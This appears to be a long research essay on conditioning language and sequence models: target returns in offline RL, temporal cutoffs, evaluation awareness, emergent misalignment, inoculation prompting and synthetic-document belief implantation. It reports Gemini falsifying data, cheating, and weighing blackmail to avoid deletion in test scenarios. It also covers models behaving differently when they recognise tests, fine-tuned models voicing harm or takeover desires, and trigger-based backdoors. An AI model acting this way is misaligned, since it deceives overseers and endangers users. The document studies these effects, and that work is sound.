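With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.5, the gap is at most 0.4 out of a possible 10. If only one trajectory in a hundred reaches the target, the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing. Rare targets are a problem because most of the trajectories that reached them may have done so by luck. In the example with the risky action, the lucky outcome has a probability of 0.1 and only 5 per cent of all trajectories earn 10, so luck could explain all of them.

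Coverage also ensures that the conditional distribution is defined. Near determinism means that high rewards are rarely due to luck. Consistency means that the total reward requested stays the same throughout an episode. If a user asks for 10, receives 4 and leaves the target at 10, the total requested rises to 14.

A model that meets its target return does as well as possible only if the target is the best achievable return, so the user must also know that return and ask for it. When outcomes are fully deterministic and, from every starting state, some trajectories earn that return, the model conditioned on it is optimal.

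Coverage gets harder to achieve as tasks get longer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task with only four states in which the model needs about 10^(H/2) trajectories to learn the better first move, where H is the number of steps. For H = 20, that is about 10 billion trajectories. Methods that estimate the value of individual actions avoid this problem because they need examples of each useful step but not of a whole successful trajectory.

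They found a similar problem in a simulation where a point moved around a plane. It earned 1 per step in a central goal region and lost 1 per step in a ring around it. The training data were random walks, and even those that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so hardly any had a positive return. Return-conditioned models trained on these walks never learned to earn a positive return. The models did much better when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

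### Joining good parts of different trajectories

Suppose an agent starts at A in some recordings, and in half of these it passes through B but always makes the wrong move there. In other recordings, it starts at B and makes the right move, which gives a reward of 1. The best plan from A is to go to B and then make the right move, but no recording shows both steps. A method that estimates values can learn that B has a value of 1, so going there from A is a good idea. For a return-conditioned model, asking for a return of 1 from A is an out-of-distribution condition because no recording that starts at A has that return.

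A network might still generalise and find the plan. To check this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two navigation tasks in which the model had to combine recordings to reach a goal. In the easy version, all recordings from the starting area moved towards places where other recordings led to the goal, and a simple return-conditioned network did almost as well as the value-based methods. In the hard version, some recordings from the starting area went the wrong way, and the same network failed. In the first half of the journey, it had been following the usual behaviour in the recordings rather than the high target, and that behaviour happened to lead towards the goal in the easy version.

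The Decision Transformer failed even in the easy version. Its input includes the whole history, and every recording with a matching history continued past the useful turning point.

The 15.8 per cent of new paths in the graph experiment are still good evidence that joining trajectories is possible. But that experiment used random walks over a very small graph, and the network generated its own targets, favouring short paths, instead of being given an arbitrary number by a user.

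### Targets above the recorded maximum

Chen and colleagues set the target for two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, at about five times the highest return in the data. They reported that targets above the recorded maximum worked in Seaquest, and concluded that the Decision Transformer can sometimes extrapolate. This is less impressive given how little the model gained over imitation without a target. It averaged 1,129 points in Seaquest, against 969 for imitation, and did slightly worse than imitation in Qbert, with 2,216 points against 2,464. Both differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

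The network's design may explain why such extreme requests hurt performance so little. A linear layer turns the target into a vector that changes in proportion to the target. The next step either rescales this vector to a standard size or, in the Atari games, applies a function whose output stays between −1 and 1. Raising the target beyond a certain point therefore changes the network's input very little, so asking for five times the maximum may have much the same effect as asking for the maximum.

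*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used nine robot tasks to test a diffusion model that predicts how an environment will develop. Performance was usually best when the target return was above the highest return in the data. This is a practical reason to set high targets, but it doesn't show that the model earned more than the best recorded agent, because a high target could help just by selecting the best behaviour the model had already learned.

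Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, say that targets become unreliable even within the recorded range, near its edges and wherever examples are sparse. Their system, Doctor, picks several targets close to the requested one, generates an action for each, estimates each action's long-term return, and takes the action whose estimate is closest to the request. After the researchers removed some of the high-return data from robot tasks, Doctor's returns were closer to the targets than those of ordinary return-conditioned models.

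This rule selects the candidate with the highest estimate when the request is for more than any candidate can deliver. That is a sensible way to handle an impossible request, but it isn't extrapolation, and it depends on the estimates being right.

A model also learns little from a label that hardly varies in training. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) used Decision Transformers to give emergency vehicles priority in traffic. A model trained only on expert behaviour learned faster than one trained on a mixture of expert, noisy and random behaviour, but it failed to generalise to other targets. Removing all the poor examples can therefore make the label less useful, because the model never learns how behaviour changes with the label's value.

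### Averaging away individual mistakes

A model can also beat its demonstrators without any reward or skill label. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained 50-million-parameter networks to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. They gave each network only games by players up to a certain rating, and the records didn't include the ratings.

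| Highest player rating in the data | Approximate rating of the model at its best |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,300 | 1,500 |
| 1,500 | No clear improvement on the players |

These gains needed a sampling temperature close to zero, at which the model nearly always plays its most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that some change like this is necessary in their setting. If the training data mix several players equally, a model that copies the data perfectly performs at the players' average level, which can't exceed the best player's.

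Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise makes one of four mistakes, each 10 per cent of the time. A model that copies these proportions also plays the best move 60 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the best move, because that is the players' most common choice. Removing disagreement made simulated survey respondents less realistic, but in chess much of the disagreement consists of mistakes.

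The majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most players share. If 60 per cent of them make the same mistake in a position, a model sampled at low temperature will make it almost every time.

Measurements of the network trained on players rated up to 1,000 fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The average estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points, but the gain was much larger in a few positions where a mistake would have greatly reduced that chance.

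Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to improve because its data were less varied. In common positions, moves did vary less in the games that included stronger players. The researchers also found that several language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. They stress that removing errors by lowering the temperature is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

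### Skill labels beyond the top of the scale

The chess experiment doesn't test whether a model can extrapolate along a skill label, because the networks were trained without one. A direct test would include players' ratings, up to 1,500, in the training records and then request moves by a player rated 2,000. It would also compare the results with those of the same network at low temperature and a requested rating of 1,500. If both played at the same level, the higher label probably only removed mistakes.

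Zhang and colleagues propose that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 doesn't resemble an error-prone player rated 2,000. If so, removing mistakes would soon stop helping, because the stronger player would know things that averaging over the weaker games couldn't supply.

With language models, the meaning of a request above the scale is often unclear. The quality tags that Korbak and colleagues used in pretraining had only two values, so a user could ask for "good" but not for anything better. Keskar and colleagues' model learned review ratings as text, and 5.0 marked praise. A rating of 7.0 could suggest an exceptional product or, equally, a lukewarm review on a scale of one to ten.

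## How language models read implausible dates, events and situations

Suppose a language model is given a news report, dated July 2050, announcing that Norway has won the football World Cup for the third time. Like a review with a rating of 7.0, the report is ambiguous because several kinds of source could have produced it, and each would continue it differently. The model could read it in at least six ways.

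| Reading | What it assumes | How the text might continue |
|---|---|---|
| True report | The match took place, and the model's data are out of date | An ordinary match report |
| Real future | The match hasn't happened yet, and the model has to forecast the report | A match report that allows for decades of change |
| Counterfactual present | Norway has somehow won three times in today's world | A match report with today's players and stadiums |
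| Fiction or hoax | Someone invented the match | A story or a joke |
| Attempt to extract something | Someone wrote the report to get a particular output, such as a betting tip | From an assistant, a cautious answer or a refusal |
| Test | Someone is checking how the model responds | Whatever answer the test seems to call for |

The user usually has one reading of the prompt in mind but can't select it directly. The model's training determines how much each reading influences the output, which can mix several of them.

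### Why a future date suggests fiction

Simple counting shows why fiction often wins. Suppose an archive holds 890 news items, 100 stories and 10 hoaxes. None of the news items has the date 2050, but 5 of the stories and 1 of the hoaxes do. For a model that matched the archive,

p(fiction | 2050) = 5 / (0 + 5 + 1) = 5/6 ≈ 83%

although stories make up only 10 per cent of the archive. The other 17 per cent goes to hoaxes, and real news gets nothing.

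The archive lacks news from 2050 only because it predates that year, so the count doesn't show how much real news people will write then. The count becomes badly misleading if people still use the model in 2050. Suppose they give it documents in the same proportions as the archive, except that half of the news items are dated 2050. Fiction would make up only 5 of the 451 documents with that date, or about 1 per cent, but the model would still estimate its share at 83 per cent because it learned from the old archive.

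Hubinger and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for a user who wants to forecast real events, such as what research an online forum will publish in 2050. A model that has never seen data from the future may assign a higher probability to someone having written the text today than to a text from 2050 having entered its training data. But training data come from many years, so a model could also predict that the data will continue into later ones. Their best guess was that the models of the time mostly wrote about a counterfactual present. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to use "today" for the real present even when they had told it to write from a future date.

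They also asked text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But its answers didn't depend consistently on how far in the future the date was. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting a report of snow in New York in July and one on US midterm elections in a year without any.

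Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They had planned to use a future date to get better research from a model, but dropped the example when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it was informal and the model is long out of date.

### Asking a model to forget

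Researchers have since run larger experiments on the reverse request, asking models to answer as if it were an earlier date. They want to test whether a model can forecast, but waiting for events to happen is slow. If a model could ignore everything after 2018, they could test it on events from 2019 instead.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested instructions of this kind with 1,667 questions of three types. Some were about facts that had changed, such as who is president. Others were about the meaning of a word such as "TikTok", which once meant only the sound of a clock. The hardest were about the consequences of an event after the cutoff. For example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

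The table shows how often the instruction changed the answer in the right direction, averaged over two wordings.

| Model | Changed facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 57% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84% | 67% | 71% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89% | 59% | 51% |

The ordinary models could avoid stating a recent fact but rarely removed its effects from other answers. The reasoning models were much better at removing those effects, but this isn't good evidence that they ignored what they knew. Each question offered two options, one that matched what had happened and one that someone at the earlier date would have expected, so a model that remembers the pandemic can use that knowledge to work out which answer the user wants.

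Models do better when two short additions to the instruction have them first restate their cutoff and then briefly recall relevant facts with their dates. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), these additions raised GPT-4o's strict success rate on the questions about consequences from 50.5 to 66.4 per cent. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1 per cent, perhaps because it recalled later events while reasoning.

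They also asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters whether each of 900 historical events, all of which it could date correctly, had ever occurred. With the basic instruction, the model gave the required "no" 67 per cent of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event, and 75 per cent of the time when it was nine years earlier. The two additions raised these rates to 91 and 89 per cent.

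Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them. Given the same basic instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 14 per cent of the questions about consequences in the first study and 57 per cent in the second, by the more lenient of the second study's two measures. One likely reason is that Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff.

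Forecasts are a harder test, because a model can let the outcome influence a probability without ever mentioning it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. About 200 questions had been settled before any of the models' training data ended, and about 276 after all of them had. The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score,

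B = (p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25.

The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap between the models' scores on the two sets. It closed 91 per cent for questions about business but 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, possibly because the training data contain so much text about elections and wars.

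The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better (0.21 against 0.23). Leaked knowledge is therefore the more likely explanation, although the comparison covers only two models.

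Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal the leak. Almost 99 per cent of the reasoning from models trained specifically to reason didn't mention later events, yet their gap was larger than the other models' (0.097 against 0.067). Exact conditioning would avoid this problem, because a perfect predictor of text from January 2023 would produce the forecasts that people could have made then, including their mistakes. An assistant is also trained to give correct answers, which may work against an instruction to ignore later events.

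### Models trained only on old text

A more expensive way to impose an early date is to leave all later text out of the training data. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They measured the probability it assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The probabilities fell around the 1913 cutoff and stayed lower for later events. For a modern Llama model, whose training data probably covered all of the events, the probabilities barely changed with the date of the event.

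The cutoff held well but not perfectly. In the worst case, one version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct extra information for 0.1 per cent of events after 1913, or 0.6 per cent when the year wasn't required. These rates are low partly because the model recalls little, since the same version correctly dated and explained only 6.2 per cent of events before 1913. A larger model, Talkie-1930, did so for 34.5 per cent of events before its own cutoff, and its rate for later events was 0.9 per cent when the year wasn't required.

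Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to wrong dates in the library records. A journal's recorded date can be the year of its first issue, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

Fine-tuning a modern model on old text is cheaper, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese, points out that it doesn't create a cutoff in the same sense. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that putting examples of old prose in the prompt didn't give a modern model a convincing period style. Output from a fine-tuned model passed an automated judge, but people could still tell it from real period prose.

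A modern model can give modern wording a higher probability even when the prompt specifies an old source. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. One version of the test measures whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than false or anachronistic ones. On fill-in-the-blank questions, Talkie-1930 did so 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model.

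When models wrote their own answers, the order reversed. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, while the best version of Talkie-1930 scored 32.9, on a scale where authentic answers would average about 90. GPT-6 Astra usually matched the style of a requested year to within about four years, but recent models still exaggerated the unusual features of old prose, for example by adding "thee" and "thou" where they didn't belong. Claude models judged the content of the answers, so the scores depend partly on how those models represent the period.

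The two results are compatible, because a large model can produce one good answer for 1884 without having accurate probabilities for everything people wrote in 1884. Conditioning in the strict sense requires those probabilities. The stated setting still matters. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong setting for each question, its score on writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

### True news that looks false

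A model can also treat a correct date as wrong. In an April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that the model had described dates in 2025 as far in the future and attributed them to an error in the computer's clock.

The best-known case came that November, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Gemini 3, told it that the year was 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had no internet connection at first and accused him of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* adds that it rejected his repeated attempts to prove the date until a web search changed its answer.

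We would expect this from the counting example. In data from before 2025, texts with a 2025 date are mostly forecasts, stories and mistakes. Once the model is in use, nearly all texts with that date are genuine. But this explanation is a guess, because nobody has reported tracing the behaviour to the training data. Other models with old training data had less trouble with the date, so post-training probably matters too.

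Stating the correct date in the prompt did not always stop a model from treating real events as fictional. In the post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the writer of a newsletter about AI describes asking Gemini 3 to edit an issue. The instructions included the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in the summary of its reasoning, Gemini 3 treated the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario" and doubted that GPT-5 existed.

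A model can also explain away search results that report unexpected events. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, another user's account, collects examples from February 2026. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro found the right answer by searching, but its reasoning described the news reports as signs of satire or an alternate reality. For other questions, it considered whether the search results were simulated, whether it was being tested, whether its clock was wrong, and whether it was being asked to predict the future. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so much of the harm was wasted computation. These examples come from one person and don't show how often the problem occurred.

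The assistant also has to run a search. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and Perplexity, a search service, also denied the news. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation, while Claude and Google's assistant didn't make the error.

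*Wired* called this expected behaviour for models with old training data. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the researchers blamed the software that decides when to search. A Perplexity spokesman said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computation to it. An improbable question can therefore get less checking than an ordinary one, even though it needs more.

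ChatGPT's flat denial was unjustified even without a search. The version *Wired* used had training data up to September 2024, which would contain no report of a capture in January 2026 whether or not it happened. The missing report therefore isn't evidence either way. The model could still have called the event unlikely, but it should have said that its information was too old to rule it out.

### When a model takes a situation for a test

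Assistants can also conclude that a situation is too strange or too convenient to be real. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for signs that a model has recognised a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose.

Researchers can look for recognition in a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier on them to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models, its AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. Given a random prompt of each kind, the classifier would therefore score the test prompt higher more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The activations do contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but that information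 could be a difference in format or topic, and it may not affect the model's behaviour.

The other common method is to have a second model, the judge, read the written reasoning and score it. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7, on which any explicit mention of a test or an artificial scenario earns at least 4 and counts as awareness. It also tells the judge to flag doubtful cases. Google DeepMind uses a scale from 0 to 5 and counts only clear statements, which score 2 or more. The same reasoning could count as awareness in one study and not in the other, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable. Both methods also miss any recognition that the tested model doesn't write down.

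A model that recognises most tests may still be bad at telling tests from real use. Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations are tests, and that a model suspects a test in 80 per cent of the tests and in 5 per cent of ordinary conversations. Only 14 per cent of its suspicions would be correct (0.008 / 0.0575). Gemini 3's reaction to the newsletter was a false alarm of this kind.

Many researchers have assumed that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, which would make test results too optimistic. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* cites a system card for Claude Opus as evidence for this assumption. Anthropic reported there that the model showed less misaligned behaviour when it mentioned being tested, and more when steering suppressed signs that it recognised a test, as in the steering test on Claude 4.5.

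Google DeepMind's results for Gemini were different. The researchers used three sets of invented scenarios. In the first, an assistant must complete patient records before an audit, but some data are missing. In the second, it must guess a secret number from unreliable hints but can cheat. In the third, it learns that a manager is about to delete it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. A judge model then read Gemini's full reasoning and classified what Gemini took the situation to be.

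| What Gemini took the scenario for | Unethical actions compared with Gemini's average |
|---|---|
| A trap meant to provoke a violation | Fewer |
| A test of safety or ethics | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

Because these effects ran in opposite directions, Gemini's overall rate of unethical actions was hardly lower when it clearly recognised that a scenario was artificial. Recording only whether a model noticed would have hidden these opposing effects. Some of the reasoning was also inconsistent. In one run, Gemini identified the scenario as an ethics test but falsified the data anyway and called the task a clever puzzle.

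The researchers don't claim that the reading caused the behaviour. A scenario with an easy way to cheat might both look like a puzzle and lead to more cheating, whatever the model concludes about it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mostly handled the same scenarios as intended, so the results may apply more to Gemini than to assistants in general. Still, they show that a model may misbehave less in real use than in a test. A model that cheats because it thinks it is playing a game might not cheat a real customer, although it might also mistake a real situation for a game.

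### Making an unlikely condition believable

Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling training texts with their dates so that a user could request a future date directly. They recommend keeping the labels as accurate as possible, because a model trained on mislabelled documents may treat a strange date as another error. Such errors get in easily, as the misdated journals in TypewriterLM's data show. Even with perfect labels, the model would still have to extrapolate to a future date, because no training text would have one.

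Training in chronological order addresses this more directly. If a model reads older documents first, each new batch is more recent than anything it has read, so forecasting later text becomes part of normal training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that with small time steps the model practises only very short forecasts, while with large steps it gets few examples. A model that predicts next week's news well might still treat a report dated 2050 as fiction.

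Existing families of dated models test only part of this idea. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date to keep later knowledge out of forecasts. A good forecast from the 2010 version would show that it had learned something useful about the future, but not that it would accept a newspaper dated 2015 as real.

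Developers could also teach assistants to expect that time has passed since their training data ends. A reader's comment under *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposes telling the model during training that search results will one day be as surprising as the news would be to someone emerging from months in a cave. This seems a sensible way to correct the model's expectations about dates, but the model would still need to judge each claim, because a model that accepted every surprising report would be easy to fool.

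For a single prompt, the usual advice is to add supporting evidence, such as the reviews and signed endorsements that Hubinger and colleagues suggest. Each detail helps only if it is more common with genuine documents than with invented ones:

new odds = old odds × p(detail | genuine) / p(detail | invented)

Suppose the odds that a prompt is genuine start at 1 to 100. Three independent details, each five times as common in genuine prompts as in invented ones, would raise the odds to 125 to 100, or a probability of about 56 per cent. If each detail were instead twice as common in invented prompts, the odds would fall to 1 to 800. The details are rarely independent, though, because the same person usually wrote all of them.

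The blackmail scenario shows that added detail can make a prompt less believable. It ruled out every way for the assistant to avoid deletion except blackmail. There was a strict deadline, only one person could stop the deletion, and the chief executive was on a ten-hour flight. Gemini listed these details in its reasoning and called them "a classic puzzle setup". Real situations usually contain irrelevant facts and more than one way out, so a prompt in which every detail points to the same action looks contrived.

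Google DeepMind recommends making tests more realistic but says this is hard. In the researchers' experience, models seldom do anything alarming unless the scenario includes some drama, and the drama often makes the scenario look artificial. Their best examples began with surprising behaviour that people had reported from real use. Even then, the behaviour usually had an innocent explanation, such as an ambiguous instruction.

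## Fine-tuning as a condition, and characters absent from the data

Some researchers think that fine-tuning, like a prompt, works as evidence. On this view, each training example makes some characters or worlds more probable and others less. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, its effects last beyond a single conversation, unlike those of a prompt.

Adam Jermyn's example is a model rewarded for text that people rate as positive. Training could lead the model to write as if people were kinder than its original data suggested, or as if the law restricted what people put on record. Both worlds produce cheerful text, so the reward can't distinguish between them. The model's other predictions would still depend on which world it reflects, since people often help strangers in a kind world but may trust each other very little in a censored one.

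Marks and colleagues describe the general idea. As with evidence in a prompt, fine-tuning on inputs x₁, x₂, … with outputs y₁, y₂, … changes the weight of each hypothesis h about a text's source, roughly as Bayes' rule would:

p(h | examples) ∝ p(h) · p(y₁ | x₁, h) · p(y₂ | x₂, h) · …

The table applies this to Jermyn's case with invented numbers.

| World | Weight before training | Share of texts that are positive | Weight after ten positive texts |
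|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Kind | 5% | 95% | 49.3% |
| Censored | 5% | 95% | 49.3% |

More positive texts would nearly rule out the ordinary world and leave the other two equally likely. If strangers return lost wallets 90 per cent of the time in the kind world and 30 per cent in the censored one, the model would put the chance at about 60 per cent, which is wrong for both. Under the formula for reward training with a KL penalty, the two worlds would also keep their original proportions. But developers don't know those proportions, and they can't be sure real training preserves them.

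### Insecure code and old bird names

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, which have no obvious connection with programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

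Marks and colleagues explain it in terms of character. Someone who slips security holes into code unprompted is more likely than most people to be malicious. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 97 per cent on a careful programmer, 2 per cent on a careless one and 1 per cent on a malicious one, and that they write insecure code 1, 20 and 80 per cent of the time respectively. After two insecure examples, the weight on the malicious programmer rises to 88 per cent.

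*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as uneven across test questions. If fine-tuning followed Bayes' rule exactly, thousands of examples would make the malicious character practically certain. Either fine-tuning follows the rule only approximately, or the new character behaves badly only on some subjects.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code and on examples of reward hacking, which means gaming the measure that scores a task. Training on control datasets of very similar examples without the bad behaviour didn't cause broad misalignment, so the cause wasn't simply fine-tuning on code or on that kind of task.

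The effect of their third dataset is harder to explain. It paired harmless questions about art, music and literature with answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers also caused some broad misalignment, while training on popular tastes didn't. Tan and colleagues propose that the model somehow detects ill intent in the odd answers, but unusual taste is ordinarily weak evidence of malice. Another possible explanation is that training on any consistent departure from the assistant's usual answers weakens its other habits.

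In a December 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, a model trained on outdated names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. A habit of using old words wouldn't explain that answer, so training must have changed something that affects both bird names and facts about the country. Marks and colleagues think it is the period in which the assistant character lives, but it could equally be the date of the document, without any inference about who is speaking.

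### Giving the same examples another explanation

If fine-tuning works as evidence, changing the context of a training example should change what the model learns from it. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for real bullying and praising the child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

Inoculation prompting applies this idea to training data. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to each training example, fine-tune the model, and leave the instruction out when people use it. Tan and colleagues first tested this on short mathematics questions with correct answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 showed both traits in general conversation too. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still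 often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

They also trained the model on a mixture of Spanish and French answers. When they added no instruction to the training data, the model later answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When they put the instruction about Spanish in front of only the Spanish answers, the model later answered reliably in French.

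In the emergent misalignment experiments, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment from all three datasets, including the one about unusual tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and continued to show it without the instruction.

Bayes' rule offers one explanation. Suppose the prompt now asks for insecure code, and both the careful and the malicious programmer comply 90 per cent of the time. Insecure code is then no longer evidence for either of them, so their relative weights stay at 97 to 1. This would also explain an earlier finding that insecure code causes less misalignment when the request gives an educational reason for it.

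Tan and colleagues suggest a second mechanism that does not require any inference about character. Under the log loss, if a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the training pressure on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. The pressure at a probability of 0.95 is therefore about a twentieth of the pressure at 0.01. If an instruction already makes the trait probable, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

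Both explanations require the instruction to describe the trait, and several tests support this. For insecure code, an instruction about subtle errors in the model's programs worked as well as the general one about malice. A closely matched instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors didn't work. Tan and colleagues also tested models that misbehaved only when a certain string appeared in the request. An instruction describing unusual behaviour in response to an unusual token largely prevented this, even though it didn't name the string. One that mentioned only malice was much less effective.

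The instruction also has to draw on something the model has already learned. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned to write in capitals when its instructions called it Alice and in Spanish when they called it Bob. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after that training.

One result fits neither explanation well. After inoculation, the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although that wording never appeared in training and mentions only insecure code. Tan and colleagues call this mysterious. Apparently the inoculated model still connects insecure code with malice, and training has only stopped that connection from affecting conversations without such an instruction.

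### Implanting facts with invented documents

A developer can also fine-tune a model to change what it treats as true. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume a claim is true. Another model then trains on them as it would on ordinary pretraining text.

If training documents count as evidence, an implausible claim should need more of them. Suppose each document is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, and that the documents are independent. Ten documents then multiply the claim's odds by 1,024. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 10 reaches a probability of 99 per cent, but one that starts at 1 to a million reaches only 0.1 per cent.

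Documents written to order aren't independent, though. They would exist whether or not the claim was true, so a careful reader who recognised their origin would learn nothing about the claim from them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether models recognise such documents. The original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that began with a warning to that effect. After training on them, it still adopted the claims, and it rated documents on the same subject as more realistic than before.

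This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning works like careful reasoning about sources. A possible reason is that the model has to predict the documents' words, and assigning the claim a higher probability improves those predictions even if the claim is invented. The evidence is indirect, because a model that can identify an invented document when asked may not use that ability during training.

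Rewriting the documents several times didn't make them look much more authentic to the original Llama model, and Claude 4 Sonnet rated the rewritten versions as more synthetic. A claim's plausibility does seem to affect how easily the model adopts it. Two changes to the experiment weakened implanted claims the most. They prevented the model from adopting egregiously false claims at all, but on another test they only reduced the effect.

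*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared this method with putting the claim in a prompt. The researchers used the standard method to make 25 models, training each on 10,000 documents about a single false claim. They also trained a model to accept any claim that its prompt listed as a fact, using 200 to 500 documents per claim, each preceded by the claim it assumed. Listing a claim in this model's prompt worked better than putting it in an ordinary model's prompt. But when users argued against the claim over several turns, this model gave it up more readily than the models with a claim trained into their weights.

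A Bayesian account might explain the difference. In a conversation, the user's objections and the claim are both evidence in the same prompt, while fine-tuning changes the model's assumptions before the conversation starts. The models in the comparison also had far more documents per claim, which could explain the difference equally well.

### The assistant as an unprecedented character

The AI assistant is a character that was almost absent from the data. The web had plenty of fictional robots, simple chatbots and helpful people, but hardly any examples of a real AI that could discuss nearly anything. The fourteen sample conversations in the 2021 prompt showed how the assistant spoke, but not what it wanted, what it knew about itself or how it would behave under pressure.

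nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that developers never properly filled these gaps. Training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless gives only a thin description of a character, so the model has to supply the rest, partly from what people write about language models. Conversations with early assistants, and commentary on them, then enter the training data of later models. This gives later assistants a precedent, but one that reflects the guesses of earlier models.

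A reader's comment under the essay compares the task to writing dialogue for an alien species. The writer knows the aliens' planet and how they evolved, but the other character asks about the aliens' favourite video games. The writer has to invent an answer and keep the rest of the story consistent with it.

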